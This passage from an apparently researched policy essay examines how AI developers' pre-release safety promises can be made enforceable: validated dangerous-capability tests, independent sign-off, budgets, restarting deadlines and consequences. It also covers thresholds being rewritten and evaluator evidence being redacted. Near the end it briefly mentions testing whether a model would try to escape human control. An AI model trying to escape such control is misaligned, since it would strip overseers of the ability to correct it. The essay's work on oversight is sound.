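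None of this evidence supports ranking the companies. Anthropic's lapses are well known largely because Anthropic described them, and a company that has published fewer lapses has not necessarily had fewer.

### A promise with the capacity written in

In an invented example, a developer promises, "Before releasing any new model, we will test whether it can carry out a cyberattack without human help." This is fairly precise, but the company could keep the promise by running a useless test the night before the release. The table adds five things to the promise.

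| Addition | Wording | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| A validated test | "The test must first catch at least nine out of ten models to which we have deliberately given this ability." | A test that dangerous models pass |
| Named staff | "The head of testing, who does not report to the product team, signs the result." | A job that belongs to everyone and so to no one |
| A budget | "The testers control 1% of the computing power used to train the model." | A cut-down test because another team needs the computers |
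| A deadline | "The testers receive the final version 30 days before release. Any change to the model restarts the 30 days." | A rushed test, or a test of an older version |
| A consequence | "If the model fails or the test is unfinished, we postpone the release and publish the reason." | A bad result that changes nothing |

The requirement for a validated test matters most, because without it the other four additions ensure that well-funded staff run a test on time, but not that the test works. It is also the hardest to write. Ten models are a small sample, so a test that catches 80% of models deliberately made dangerous would meet the standard more than a third of the time, though one that catches 60% would do so only about once in 20 tries. These models may also be easier to catch than ones that became dangerous by accident.

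The deadline is likely to meet the most resistance. If six weeks matters a lot in this race, so does a 30-day wait that restarts after every change. Staff would be tempted to call some changes too small to count, so the company would have to define "change" or let the head of testing decide.

Written additions can mean as little as the original promise. A company can name a head of testing whom nobody listens to, just as nearly every factory in Boudreau's trial had a safety committee on paper. In that trial, pressure from buyers raised compliance mainly at better-managed factories. This suggests that the consequence in the last row would achieve little at a company without the staff and tests in the rows above.

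Besides confirming that each control exists, a reviewer of such a list could assess whether each process has reached a target level of maturity, an approach Homewood and colleagues also describe. This takes more judgement but comes closer to measuring capacity. Brundage and colleagues would add an expiry condition, so that a finding lapses automatically when its main assumptions stop being true. In the example, the test would lose its validated status once new models started to saturate it.

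### Is precision still worth demanding?

Even if lack of capacity is the main problem, outsiders may still have reason to argue about wording, because vague commitments let developers hide how little capacity they have. A company can promise to "evaluate risks responsibly" without ever admitting that its test doesn't work, but if it promises a test with a known detection rate, it has to build the test or explain why it can't.

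*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) supports part of this case. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Anthropic's threshold for automated research was more definite, so METR could at least say that the company's models had plausibly crossed it. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

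But a company can also rewrite a threshold, as Anthropic did for automated research and biological weapons in its August report. Mowshowitz expects developers to find a way around any threshold that a model crosses in an apparently harmless way, and would prefer them to honour it even when that seems pointless. He also accepts that companies won't write strict rules if they can never loosen them. This is close to Amodei's defence of flexibility, and it is a fair point while the methods are changing this fast, but it would be more convincing if someone other than the company had to approve the change.

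Before companies write exact safety standards, Cotra wants them and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence, so that other scientists can judge it for themselves. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, so an exact standard written now might lock in a bad test.

AI developers can already state exactly which version of a model they tested, how long they tested it, who signed the result and what they will do if the result is unclear. Being this exact would also show outsiders where a developer lacks capacity, because a developer that can't say how often its test catches a dangerous model probably doesn't know.

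Commercial secrecy limits what outside evaluators can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason to hide how a model is trained, but a much weaker reason to hide how often a safety test fails.
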